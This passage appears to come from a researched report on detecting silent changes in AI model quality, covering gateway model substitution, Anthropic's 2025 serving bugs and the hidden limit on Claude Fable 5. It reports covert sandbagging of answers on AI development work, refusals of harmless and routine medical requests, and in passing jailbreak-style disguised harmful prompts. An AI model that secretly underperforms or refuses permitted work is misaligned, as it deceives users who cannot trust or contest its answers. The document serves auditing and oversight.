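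Safety results also changed. The researchers disguised harmful requests to get past the models' safeguards, then graded how harmful the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. With one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one shadow API, a difference too small to be meaningful. A safety researcher who used the shadow APIs could have reported that Gemini was safer than it was.

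### Four checks on a gateway

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) present GateScope, which checks for model substitution and other problems. They first measured 24 models through the official APIs, then tested 10 commercial gateways.

To detect model switching, GateScope asks 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography. Each model has its own classifier, which examines features such as an answer's correctness and number of reasoning steps. The classifiers recognised 97% of GPT-5's answers from the official API. Across nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%. A low figure suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, because instructions added by a gateway could also change the length and format of answers.

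The second check tests whether a gateway secretly drops part of a long conversation or cuts off answers. Over 25 turns, GateScope gives the model an identity and a user preference, changes the preference partway through, and asks about both at three points. In five runs through the official API, GPT-4o passed all 15 memory checks. Through one gateway it passed six, possibly because the gateway shortened the history or used a weaker model. But GPT-4o-mini did better through another gateway (13 of 15) than through the official API (8 of 15), so a model can score higher or lower through a gateway than through the official API.

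For billing, GateScope calculates the expected cost from the gateway's published prices:

C = (n_in − n_cached) × p_in + n_cached × p_cached + n_out × p_out

where each n is a number of tokens and each p is a price per token. Cached tokens are repeated input that the provider has already processed and usually charges less for. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged the expected amount, one charged 7.6% too much and one 62.8% too much. These figures rest on the gateway's own token counts, so GateScope also counts the tokens locally and compares the two, to catch a gateway that inflates its counts.

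The last check measures how much response times vary. The gateway with the 13% result for GPT-5 also had the most variable response times on GPT-4o. On mathematics questions, their standard deviation was 110% of the average, compared with 63% for the official API. Lin and colleagues treat response times only as supporting evidence, since network problems and busy servers can also make them vary.

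### Sending the same probes by both routes

Suppose the company with the code-review tool buys its model through a gateway, and customers complain of vague answers about exploits. The company can open an account with the provider and send the same probes by both routes, including some ordinary questions about the same code. It should alternate between the routes, so that an outage or update affects both. It should also set everything it can explicitly, including the snapshot, temperature, output limit, reasoning effort and system prompt. After enough repeats for a two-sample test, there are four possible outcomes:

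| Gateway | Direct | Where to look first | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The company's own software, or a fault that has passed | Interference with only some requests, or only with real customers' requests |
| Bad | Good | The gateway, or a company behind it | Different defaults, or the provider's limits on the gateway's account |
| Bad | Bad | The provider | The company's own prompt, or the model's normal limits |
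| Good | Bad | The provider's own API, or its treatment of the company's account | The gateway serves a different version or uses another host |

In *What the Middleman Delivers* (October 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 20 gateways that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose questions that the official models usually got right and cheaper models often got wrong, and asked each one five times. Nine gateways gave significantly different results from the official API for at least one model. In the most extreme case, Opus 5 answered every question correctly through the official API but only 41% through one gateway. As a control, the researchers compared two sets of official answers collected three days apart and found no significant difference.

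In repeat measurements 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine gateways that had differed still did, three no longer did, and two others had started to. A single comparison can therefore miss a problem or detect one that soon disappears.

Price was only a rough guide to which gateways differed. In the first round, seven of the ten cheap gateways differed, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and accuracy in their smaller sample.

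If the answers are bad only through the gateway, the provider could still be responsible. In Wu and colleagues' second round, Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests through one gateway, but only one through the official API. Apart from the refusals, the answers did not differ significantly. This looks more like a filter than a weaker model, but the filter could belong to either the gateway or the provider. A provider may restrict a gateway's account because of what other customers send through it. Some gateways let customers use their own provider keys, so both routes use the same account and an account restriction can't explain the difference.

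Bad answers can also appear only on the direct route, as in Spörer's test of Moonshot's API. If both routes give bad answers, the gateway is probably not the cause, but the company still needs saved answers to show that the provider changed anything.

### Differences with innocent causes

The two routes can differ even when nobody has replaced the model or filtered the request. The simplest reason is that they use different defaults for a setting the deployer left out, such as temperature or reasoning effort. A gateway may also add a system prompt. Miao and colleagues measured how easily such changes can mislead a test. Their audit, which costs less than five cents, asks an endpoint 250 times to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, then compares its choices with the official model's. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer in lowercase or in JSON, a structured text format,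 at least 99% of audits reported a difference, although the model had not changed. Even a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit could trigger frequent false alarms for some models.

Token counts can help reveal added text. For one question, the official API reported 36 input tokens, while three of the gateways Wu and colleagues studied reported about 4,400. The extra tokens could be a long hidden prompt or false accounting. At one of these gateways, the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent, so the customer paid for the extra tokens whether or not they were real. Another gateway added about 59,500 tokens to a typical request. Its answers mentioned disabled tools, which suggests that it wrapped each request in instructions for a coding assistant. Such a wrapper could explain that gateway's lower accuracy even if the model was unchanged. If the gateway advertises the wrapper,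 it is part of the product.

Numerical precision and hardware also cause differences. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared pairs of companies that served the same model. Their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to number formats and low-level software. Exact matching is even less useful. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several API services and to their own copies of two open models, with every model set to pick its top-scoring token. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly. These differences matter less when the gateway passes requests to the original provider, because requests sent through the gateway and requests sent directly then run on the same company's machines.

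### Substitutes that the tests miss

A gateway can also secretly serve a quantised model, a copy in a coarser numerical format, which a comparison is unlikely to catch. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, but the classifiers could tell the original from the quantised copy only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. The deployer may not lose much in such cases, although quantising the smaller Llama 3 8B lowered its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 15%.

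Asking the model its name doesn't help. The answers gave the model family but not the size or format, and a system prompt beginning "You are LLaMA" usually made other models misidentify themselves.

Mixed routing, where a substitute answers only some requests, can defeat Model Equality Testing. When an 8-bit copy supplied a fifth of the answers, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. Substitution is much harder to detect when the models are similar. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 always raised an alarm, but using GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from Astra's own family, did so only 4% of the time. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same substitutes to choose their questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes a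 different method, which prompts the model for random numbers or strings. Among pairs of models that it could distinguish well enough, this method detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average.

### Proof from the hardware

Cai and colleagues conclude that no test based on outputs can reliably catch a determined cheat, and suggest hardware attestation instead. The company runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The process has four steps:

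1. As the machine starts, the processor computes a hash (a short code that changes if the data change) of the software it loads.
2. That software checks the rest of the disk, including the program that runs the model.
3. The program checks the hash of the model's weights.
4. The processor signs a report, which the customer checks against the published software. The customer also checks that the encrypted connection ends inside the protected environment.

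Attestation can keep the weights secret. The customer of a closed model learns only that the model's name always corresponds to the same hash of the weights, which is enough to rule out a silent replacement. But the company has to publish the program that runs the model, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation also wouldn't reveal a refusal that the company had trained into the weights before computing the hash.

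Confidential computing seems to reduce speed only modestly. On an Nvidia H100 chip running a small Llama model, Cai and colleagues measured a 3% loss of total output with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip. For Nvidia's newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports losses of 1% to 3% with careful configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Its publisher, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in the technology.

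A gateway normally decrypts each request and sends it on over a new connection, so the customer's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, not at the protected machine that runs the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) therefore proposes running the gateway's own software in a trusted execution environment. *AEX* (2026) makes the lighter proposal of adding a signed statement to each response, tying that response to a particular request. This could expose tampering along the way, but a signature alone doesn't prove which model wrote the answer.

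*FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a mathematical proof that a customer could check on an ordinary computer. The provider would commit in advance to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, then prove that it used them to produce an answer, without revealing the weights or the model's design. The proof would still pass if a small share of tokens broke the sampling rule, up to a public limit.

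## When the cause was a bug: Anthropic's 2025 quality problems

In August 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. The complaints multiplied towards the end of the month, and some users accused the company of weakening its models to save money. Anthropic had already admitted to one fault, which affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025). On 9 September it reported two more on its status page and denied that it ever degraded quality intentionally (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published eight days later, attributes the problems to three bugs in the systems that serve the models. If that is right, none of this was upstream interference, because nobody meant to make the answers worse.

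### The three faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can use it through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

The first fault was a routing error that sent some ordinary, shorter requests to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4, which could read a million tokens at once. Those servers gave worse answers to the shorter requests, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The error affected few requests at first, but on 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more to the wrong servers.

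The second fault corrupted the generated text. Engineers installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers, and a speed optimization then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Before Claude's serving software picks a token, it narrows the choice to the most likely tokens, which together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. To find these quickly on TPUs, it used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. Because of the compiler error, the method sometimes dropped the most likely token instead. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. If the first is dropped,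 the second appears 60% of the time instead of 6%, and the third 40% instead of 4%.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the steps could differ on which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding the compiler error.

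| Fault | Models affected | Dates on Anthropic's API | Share of requests there | Bedrock and Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | At most 0.18% on Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25–28 August | Not published | Unaffected |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September | Not published | Unaffected |
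| Compiler error | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; reversed for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September | Not published | Unaffected |

Anthropic says the routing fix took until 16 September to reach all of its own platform and until 18 September to reach all of Bedrock.

### Why users disagreed

For about a week from 26 August, all three faults may have affected Sonnet 4 at once, while Haiku 3.5 had only the compiler error and Opus 4.1 had only the corrupted text. Bedrock customers were unlikely to notice anything, because the peak share of misrouted requests there was about a ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own API. On Vertex AI, the peak share was less than one request in 250,000.

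Even on Anthropic's own service, users of the same model had very different experiences because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. For example, if 0.8% of requests were misrouted across 1,000 conversations of ten requests each, and each request were routed independently, about 77 conversations would contain an answer from a wrong server, and nearly all of those would contain just one. If the routing were perfectly sticky, only eight conversations would be affected, but every answer in them would come from the wrong server. Users in those eight conversations would be certain that the model had got worse, while users in the other 992 would notice no change.

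About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic didn't publish how many of them were seriously affected and how many got only one slightly worse answer.

Sticky routing also undermines the simplest test for a change. The earlier calculation with refusals on Monday and Tuesday assumed that every request was independent. If ten repeats in one conversation all go to the same server, they provide little more evidence than one, and the p-value will be far too small. A deployer can reduce the problem by sending each repeat in a new conversation and spreading the repeats over several hours.

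### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group. None of this caught the problems users were reporting. One of several reasons Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still end in the right answer.

A small share of bad answers is also very hard to detect in a benchmark score. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right and every misrouted answer is wrong, which is surely too pessimistic. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls to 79.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% level, a tester would need about 62,000 questions before the change and as many after it, by the formula used earlier for tied tokens. If 16% were misrouted, about 180 each time would be enough. The test questions must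 also pass through the faulty part of the system. Anthropic has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on the production servers to catch errors like the routing one.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation because engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change, which looked routine.

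User reports became frequent enough in late August for Anthropic to open an investigation, and specific examples from users helped its engineers separate the bugs. The engineers first saw the compiler error in Haiku 3.5, then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 matched the same pattern. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

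Some outside engineers thought better testing would have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who pointed to "the apparent absence of unit tests", small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Hearn noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler error printed the results without checking them.

### What an outsider could have seen

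The foreign characters were the best clue that the cause was a bug. A provider that wants to save money or discourage questions about exploits has no reason to put a Thai greeting in an English answer. A deployer can also look for these characters easily, by counting the answers that contain a script neither the question nor the task calls for. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

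Differences between platforms are weaker evidence. If Sonnet 4 performed worse through Anthropic's API than through Amazon Bedrock, the cause was probably in how the model was served, not in its weights. But the same difference would appear if a company secretly cut costs on its own servers and not on Amazon's. Two of the three faults affected only Anthropic's own API, as deliberate cost-cutting might have.

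Problems that persist for certain users are also ambiguous, because either sticky routing or an account restriction could cause them. The deployer can open a new conversation from the same account. If the answers return to normal, sticky routing becomes more likely and an account restriction less likely.

Like the South Korean tracking script, the faults did not depend on the subject of the request, so a control measurement with ordinary questions would have been evidence against a filter on exploits. It would not have ruled against general throttling, which is what users suspected.

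Those users might have looked for a daily pattern in quality to test whether Anthropic weakened its models at busy times. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but a bug alone could produce such a pattern. The compiler error appeared only at some batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), and batches tend to be larger when the service is busy.

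### Different answers at temperature 0

Batch size also helps explain why a healthy model can give different answers at temperature 0, where chance should play no part. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removed the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

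One customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The software divides up long sums differently depending on the batch size, the number of requests processed together, and this changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, argues that many engineers were mostly wrong to attribute varying answers to the unpredictable order in which a chip's many cores finish their work. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

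Thinking Machines tested this by giving an open Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", a small split of the kind that can lead to quite different texts.

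The company then replaced the software with a version that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the new software and 42 after some improvement.

So a change of wording at temperature 0 doesn't indicate interference or even a fault. Rounding can switch an answer from "Queens" to "New York City", which are both correct, but it doesn't systematically favour bad tokens over good ones, so it is a poor explanation for consistently worse answers. If a provider served a model in the fully repeatable way, outside testing would be much easier, because a single changed answer to the same request would prove that the model, software or hardware had changed.

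### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

A second wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, is another test of these clues. Users said that Claude Code had become less intelligent and more forgetful. In April, Anthropic traced the reports to three changes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
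- On 26 March, it began to delete the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This was supposed to happen once, but a bug made it happen on every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. One of its tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

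Two of the clues from 2025 recurred. The problems varied by product, affecting Claude Code, Cowork and the toolkit for building agents but not the API itself. They also persisted for some users, because the deletion bug, once triggered, lasted for the rest of the session. But no strange characters appeared, and without them the pattern doesn't distinguish a bug from a deliberate change.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately to shorten waits. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. It announced this in Claude Code and let users adjust the setting, so the change was not hidden. Anthropic writes in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be literally true, because the model stayed the same and only Claude Code's effort setting changed, but a user who missed the notice could still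 have gotten slightly worse results without knowing why.

Anthropic's tests again failed to catch the problems, for partly different reasons. Many employees used other builds of the program, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. The bug also got past unit tests, so more of the tests Hearn wanted might not have been enough. Users' reports again led Anthropic to the causes.

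This time there was also outside evidence from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ (2026), these symptoms closely matched Anthropic's explanation, although the explanation did not confirm everything in the audit. A user could establish from saved logs that the model's behaviour had changed, but not that one cause was a changed default and another a faulty deletion.

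### How far outsiders could check the account

The main evidence that the 2025 problems were bugs is Anthropic's own account. Outsiders could confirm some of it, because users had seen the stray characters and Anthropic published a short program that triggered the compiler error. The program shows that the error existed, but not how many of Claude's answers it spoiled. The figures of 0.8% and 16% come from internal records, and there are no figures for the other two faults.

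Anthropic also had a motive to prefer this explanation, because admitting a bug is less damaging than admitting secret throttling. But a false account would have been risky. Anthropic blamed an error in Google's compiler and gave figures for Amazon's and Google's platforms, so engineers at both companies might have been able to contradict it. The account is probably true, given its detail and the fixes.

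The postmortem's account may still be incomplete. On 9 September Anthropic listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by what appears to be the compiler error, but by the time of the postmortem its engineers had failed to reproduce the error on that model. In the same notice, Anthropic mentioned continuing reports that Opus 4.1 had got worse. The only fault that the postmortem ties to Opus 4.1 ended on 28 August. Any complaints about its answers after that date could have come from chance bad answers, from users being more suspicious after a real fault, or from another problem that Anthropic had not found or not disclosed.

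## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work

When Anthropic explained the Claude Code complaints in April 2026, it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Less than two months later it released a model with a safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers without telling the user.

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra safety classifiers. Three kinds of request triggered a visible response: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). If a classifier flagged one of these in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice saying so.

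Anthropic treated a fourth kind of request differently. The original system card, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes at length, calls it "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples are pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". The card gave three examples of how this could work:

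- Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the serving software adds to the model's internal calculations as it writes, which pushes the answer in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone. The provider can then switch those weights on for some requests and off for others.

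Anthropic did not say which of these it used. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the safeguard only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which a user might have noticed. Anthropic tracked these failures as possible signs of distress in the model and reports that the launched version did not increase such signs.

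The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limit secretly weakened the model on specific requests, which is the hardest kind of upstream interference to detect.

### Where Anthropic disclosed it, and the reversal

In its launch post, Anthropic listed the three visible areas and promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." The post did not mention the fourth area, so anyone who read only the post would reasonably have concluded that every new limit came with a notice. Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit in section 1.5 of a 319-page system card, in the passage that Ready and others then publicised. A customer who read that passage would know that the limit existed, but not whether it had affected any particular answer.

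*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours and came from both open-source researchers who often criticise Anthropic and safety experts who usually side with it. On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The system card's changelog records the new safeguard on 11 June.

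Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. In the system card, Anthropic had cited the danger of speeding up other AI developers. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the safeguards protect an American lead in chips and the software that runs them.

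According to the card, the original limit weakened Fable 5 itself and did not switch to another model, although some press reports later described it as a secret switch to a weaker one. An investigator can test for a switch to Opus 4.8 by comparing suspicious answers with that model's, but no public model matches a weakened Fable 5.

The visible fallbacks were much easier to study. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators counted them. Artificial Analysis found that roughly 8% of its tasks fell back to Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% with the fallback answers included and at 55.56% with every refusal counted as a failure. The evaluators could therefore measure how much the safeguards had changed a score. Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so they still had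 to check carefully.

A visible refusal doesn't always reveal its cause, either. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused routine diagnoses of inherited metabolic disease and ordinary exam questions for medical students. The paper could not establish from the API whether the documented classifier was responsible, since this material seemed far outside the classifier's stated scope. The classifier probably was responsible, because Anthropic's launch post says that Fable 5 would, for the time being, fall back on "most requests related to biology and chemistry", which covers a good deal of medicine.

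### The reasons for hiding it

Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without equally good safeguards. The company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about the developers who were most willing to break those terms.

This argument supports limiting the help but not hiding the limit, since a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 withholds the same help. Secrecy might slow a rival down more, because a developer who doesn't know the answers are weak may keep relying on them. Anthropic did not give that reason, and slowing rivals this way comes close to what one critic quoted by Goldman called "secret sabotage".

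The limit itself is also disputed. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while denying it to others, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Anthropic would have to argue that it is more careful than its rivals, which may be true, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Interconnects sees the measure as a way to defend the company's market position. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, replies that a company may legitimately refuse to help its competitors even if its motive is partly commercial.

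The better argument for secrecy is that a visible block lets anyone testing a safeguard see which requests trigger it. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, "which takes time to get right". It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that more harmless requests would trigger the safeguard while the classifiers improved.

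This trade-off is real, so the change the critics won also has a downside for some of them. thezvi accepts the reasoning but still rejects the policy. If 0.03% of requests trigger a hidden limit but 3% come from people who worry about it, the worry does more damage than a visible limit that triggers ten times as often. The 3% is hypothetical, but the general point seems right. When a visible limit triggers by mistake, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, whereas a hidden limit gives every user who works near the restricted subject a reason to doubt every answer.

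The feedback argument, that hiding a safeguard makes it harder to defeat, also leaves open why Anthropic did not hide its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where failure would be worse.

Anthropic's statement suggests part of the reason it hid only the limit on AI development. By the time of the launch, an outside bug bounty had put more than 1,000 hours into attacking the classifiers without finding a universal way past them. Anthropic reported nothing comparable for the limit on AI development, so it may have used secrecy in place of testing it had not had time to do. There are other possible reasons for treating the other topics differently, which Anthropic did not give. A weakened answer about a weapon might still reveal too much, so a full block is safer. A doctor or network defender who unknowingly acts on a weakened answer could also harm somebody. But faulty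 code for training an AI model can do harm too, so the risk of unknowing harm is also a reason not to hide the limit on AI development.

### The objections to hiding it

After the reversal, Anthropic asked people to flag wrongly blocked requests through a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. Under the hidden version, someone whose harmless request triggered the safeguard could have reported only a disappointing answer, because they couldn't see that the safeguard had been triggered.

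The 0.03% figure measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it acts on the wrong person, as mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*. Anthropic could reply that a narrow safeguard makes few mistakes, but those mistakes could still be a large share of the requests it flags. Suppose that 0.01% of all requests are frontier development and the classifier catches every one. If it also flags 0.02% of traffic by mistake, the total is 0.03%, and two thirds of the flagged requests come from people doing nothing Anthropic wanted to prevent. "Very few false positives" would then be true as a share of traffic but badly misleading as a share of flagged requests. Nobody outside the company could check either figure.

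A provider could also widen a hidden limit from chip design to all machine learning, and its customers would see only somewhat worse answers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* adds that once a company has built the machinery for such changes, a government could press it to use that machinery for other purposes. Anthropic did publish this limit when it could have said nothing, though, and an employee might have exposed an undisclosed expansion. This offers some protection, but it depends on the company and its staff rather than on anything a customer can test.

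The limit could also catch research on making AI safer. A researcher who studies how training gives a model bad habits has to train models, and may use much the same software as a company building a commercial one. Anthropic replied that it had aimed the limit narrowly, and the revised card still says the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Its three examples describe large-scale engineering more than typical academic work. But Anthropic had not published its full definition, so a researcher near the boundary could not know whether the limit covered a project. With the visible version, the researcher can at least find out and exclude the affected answers from an experiment.

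A loss of trust underlies all of this. Interconnects calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". Forethought identifies a more specific conflict with Claude's constitution, the document of values that Anthropic uses in training. There, Anthropic asks the model to help as well as it can or make clear that it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response", which means deliberately performing below its ability. Anthropic then placed the model inside a system that sandbagged responses despite this training.

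thezvi responds that every AI company inhibits some answers in ways users can't see, for example when training makes a model avoid sexual or violent content. The comparison only goes so far. Inhibitions from training are part of the model that everyone gets under that name, whereas this limit treated some requests as worthy of a worse model than the one the customer had paid for.

Such doubts are hard to settle afterwards. For example, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference (running trained models on graphics chips), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). Inference is not among the system card's three examples, but it is close to them. The firm may have run into the limit, or it may have received ordinary bad answers and blamed the limit for them.

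### Whether outsiders could have found it

Suppose Anthropic had left the passage out of the system card. An outsider might begin by sending a random sample of ordinary requests. If each has a 0.03% chance of triggering the limit, the chance that at least one of n requests does so is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. But triggering the limit doesn't mean detecting it, because the one affected answer would carry no error or notice and would look like any other mediocre answer among the 10,000.

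Measuring average quality would not reveal the limit either. Suppose graders accept 80% of normal answers and only 50% of weakened ones. The limit would lower the overall acceptance rate by 0.03% of 30 percentage points, or 0.009 points. An investigator would need about 310 million requests with the limit and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level, by the formula used earlier for tied tokens.

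The organisations that Anthropic expected to affect had a better chance of detecting the limits. If all the limited traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, about 30% of their requests would have triggered the limits. The true share was probably lower, because companies that build AI models are likely to send more requests than average. A few laboratories might still have noticed a problem, even though almost no other customers would have.

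A better test pairs tasks inside and outside a suspected topic, like the earlier adaptation of the Twitter replay experiment. One task might ask for code that spreads language model training over many machines, and its partner for code that spreads a weather simulation over the same machines. Both need similar engineering, and automatic tests can score both. If the acceptance rate were 50% for the training tasks and 80% for their partners, about 36 tasks of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. If only half of the training tasks triggered the limit, the gap would shrink to 15 points and the test would need about 135 of each.

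The investigator also has to think of the right topic. Without the system card, AI development would have been one of many candidates. Testing 50 topics with a Bonferroni correction would take about 78 tasks of each kind per topic, or 7,800 in all. A well-funded evaluator could run that many, but might still miss a limit on something narrower than any of the 50 topics.

The test's main weakness is that it has no unrestricted version of Fable 5 as the reference copy. Without one, a 30-point gap between training code and weather code may mean only that the training tasks are harder.

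Anthropic had a version without the limit, but outsiders did not. Mythos 5 was available only to partners, and the launch post describes only its cyber and biology safeguards as lifted, so even partners could not have assumed that it lacked this limit. Saved answers from Fable 5 would not have helped, because the limit was in place from its first day. The reversal did not provide a control either, because flagged requests that had gone to a weakened Fable 5 no longer went to Fable 5 at all.

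The investigator could use another model, such as Opus 4.8, as the reference and check whether Fable 5's lead shrinks on the suspected topic. This requires comparing four sets of results instead of two, which raises the number of tasks needed from 36 of each kind to about 64. A bigger problem is that leads vary for reasons unrelated to interference, and adding more tasks won't correct for that. According to the system card, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, but by only 1.6 points on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer. Safeguards can't explain the difference, because Fable 5 scored within half a point of Mythos 5 on both.

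An outside investigator could easily have mistaken another result in the same card for a hidden limit. Anthropic measures how much each model can speed up the training of a small language model, a task close to the restricted subject. Opus 4.7 achieved an average speedup of about 51 times, while the newer Opus 4.8 achieved 33. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further improvements and judged the result good enough, although its best attempts came close to its predecessor's best. Anthropic attributes the result to the model's working habits and mentions no safeguard.

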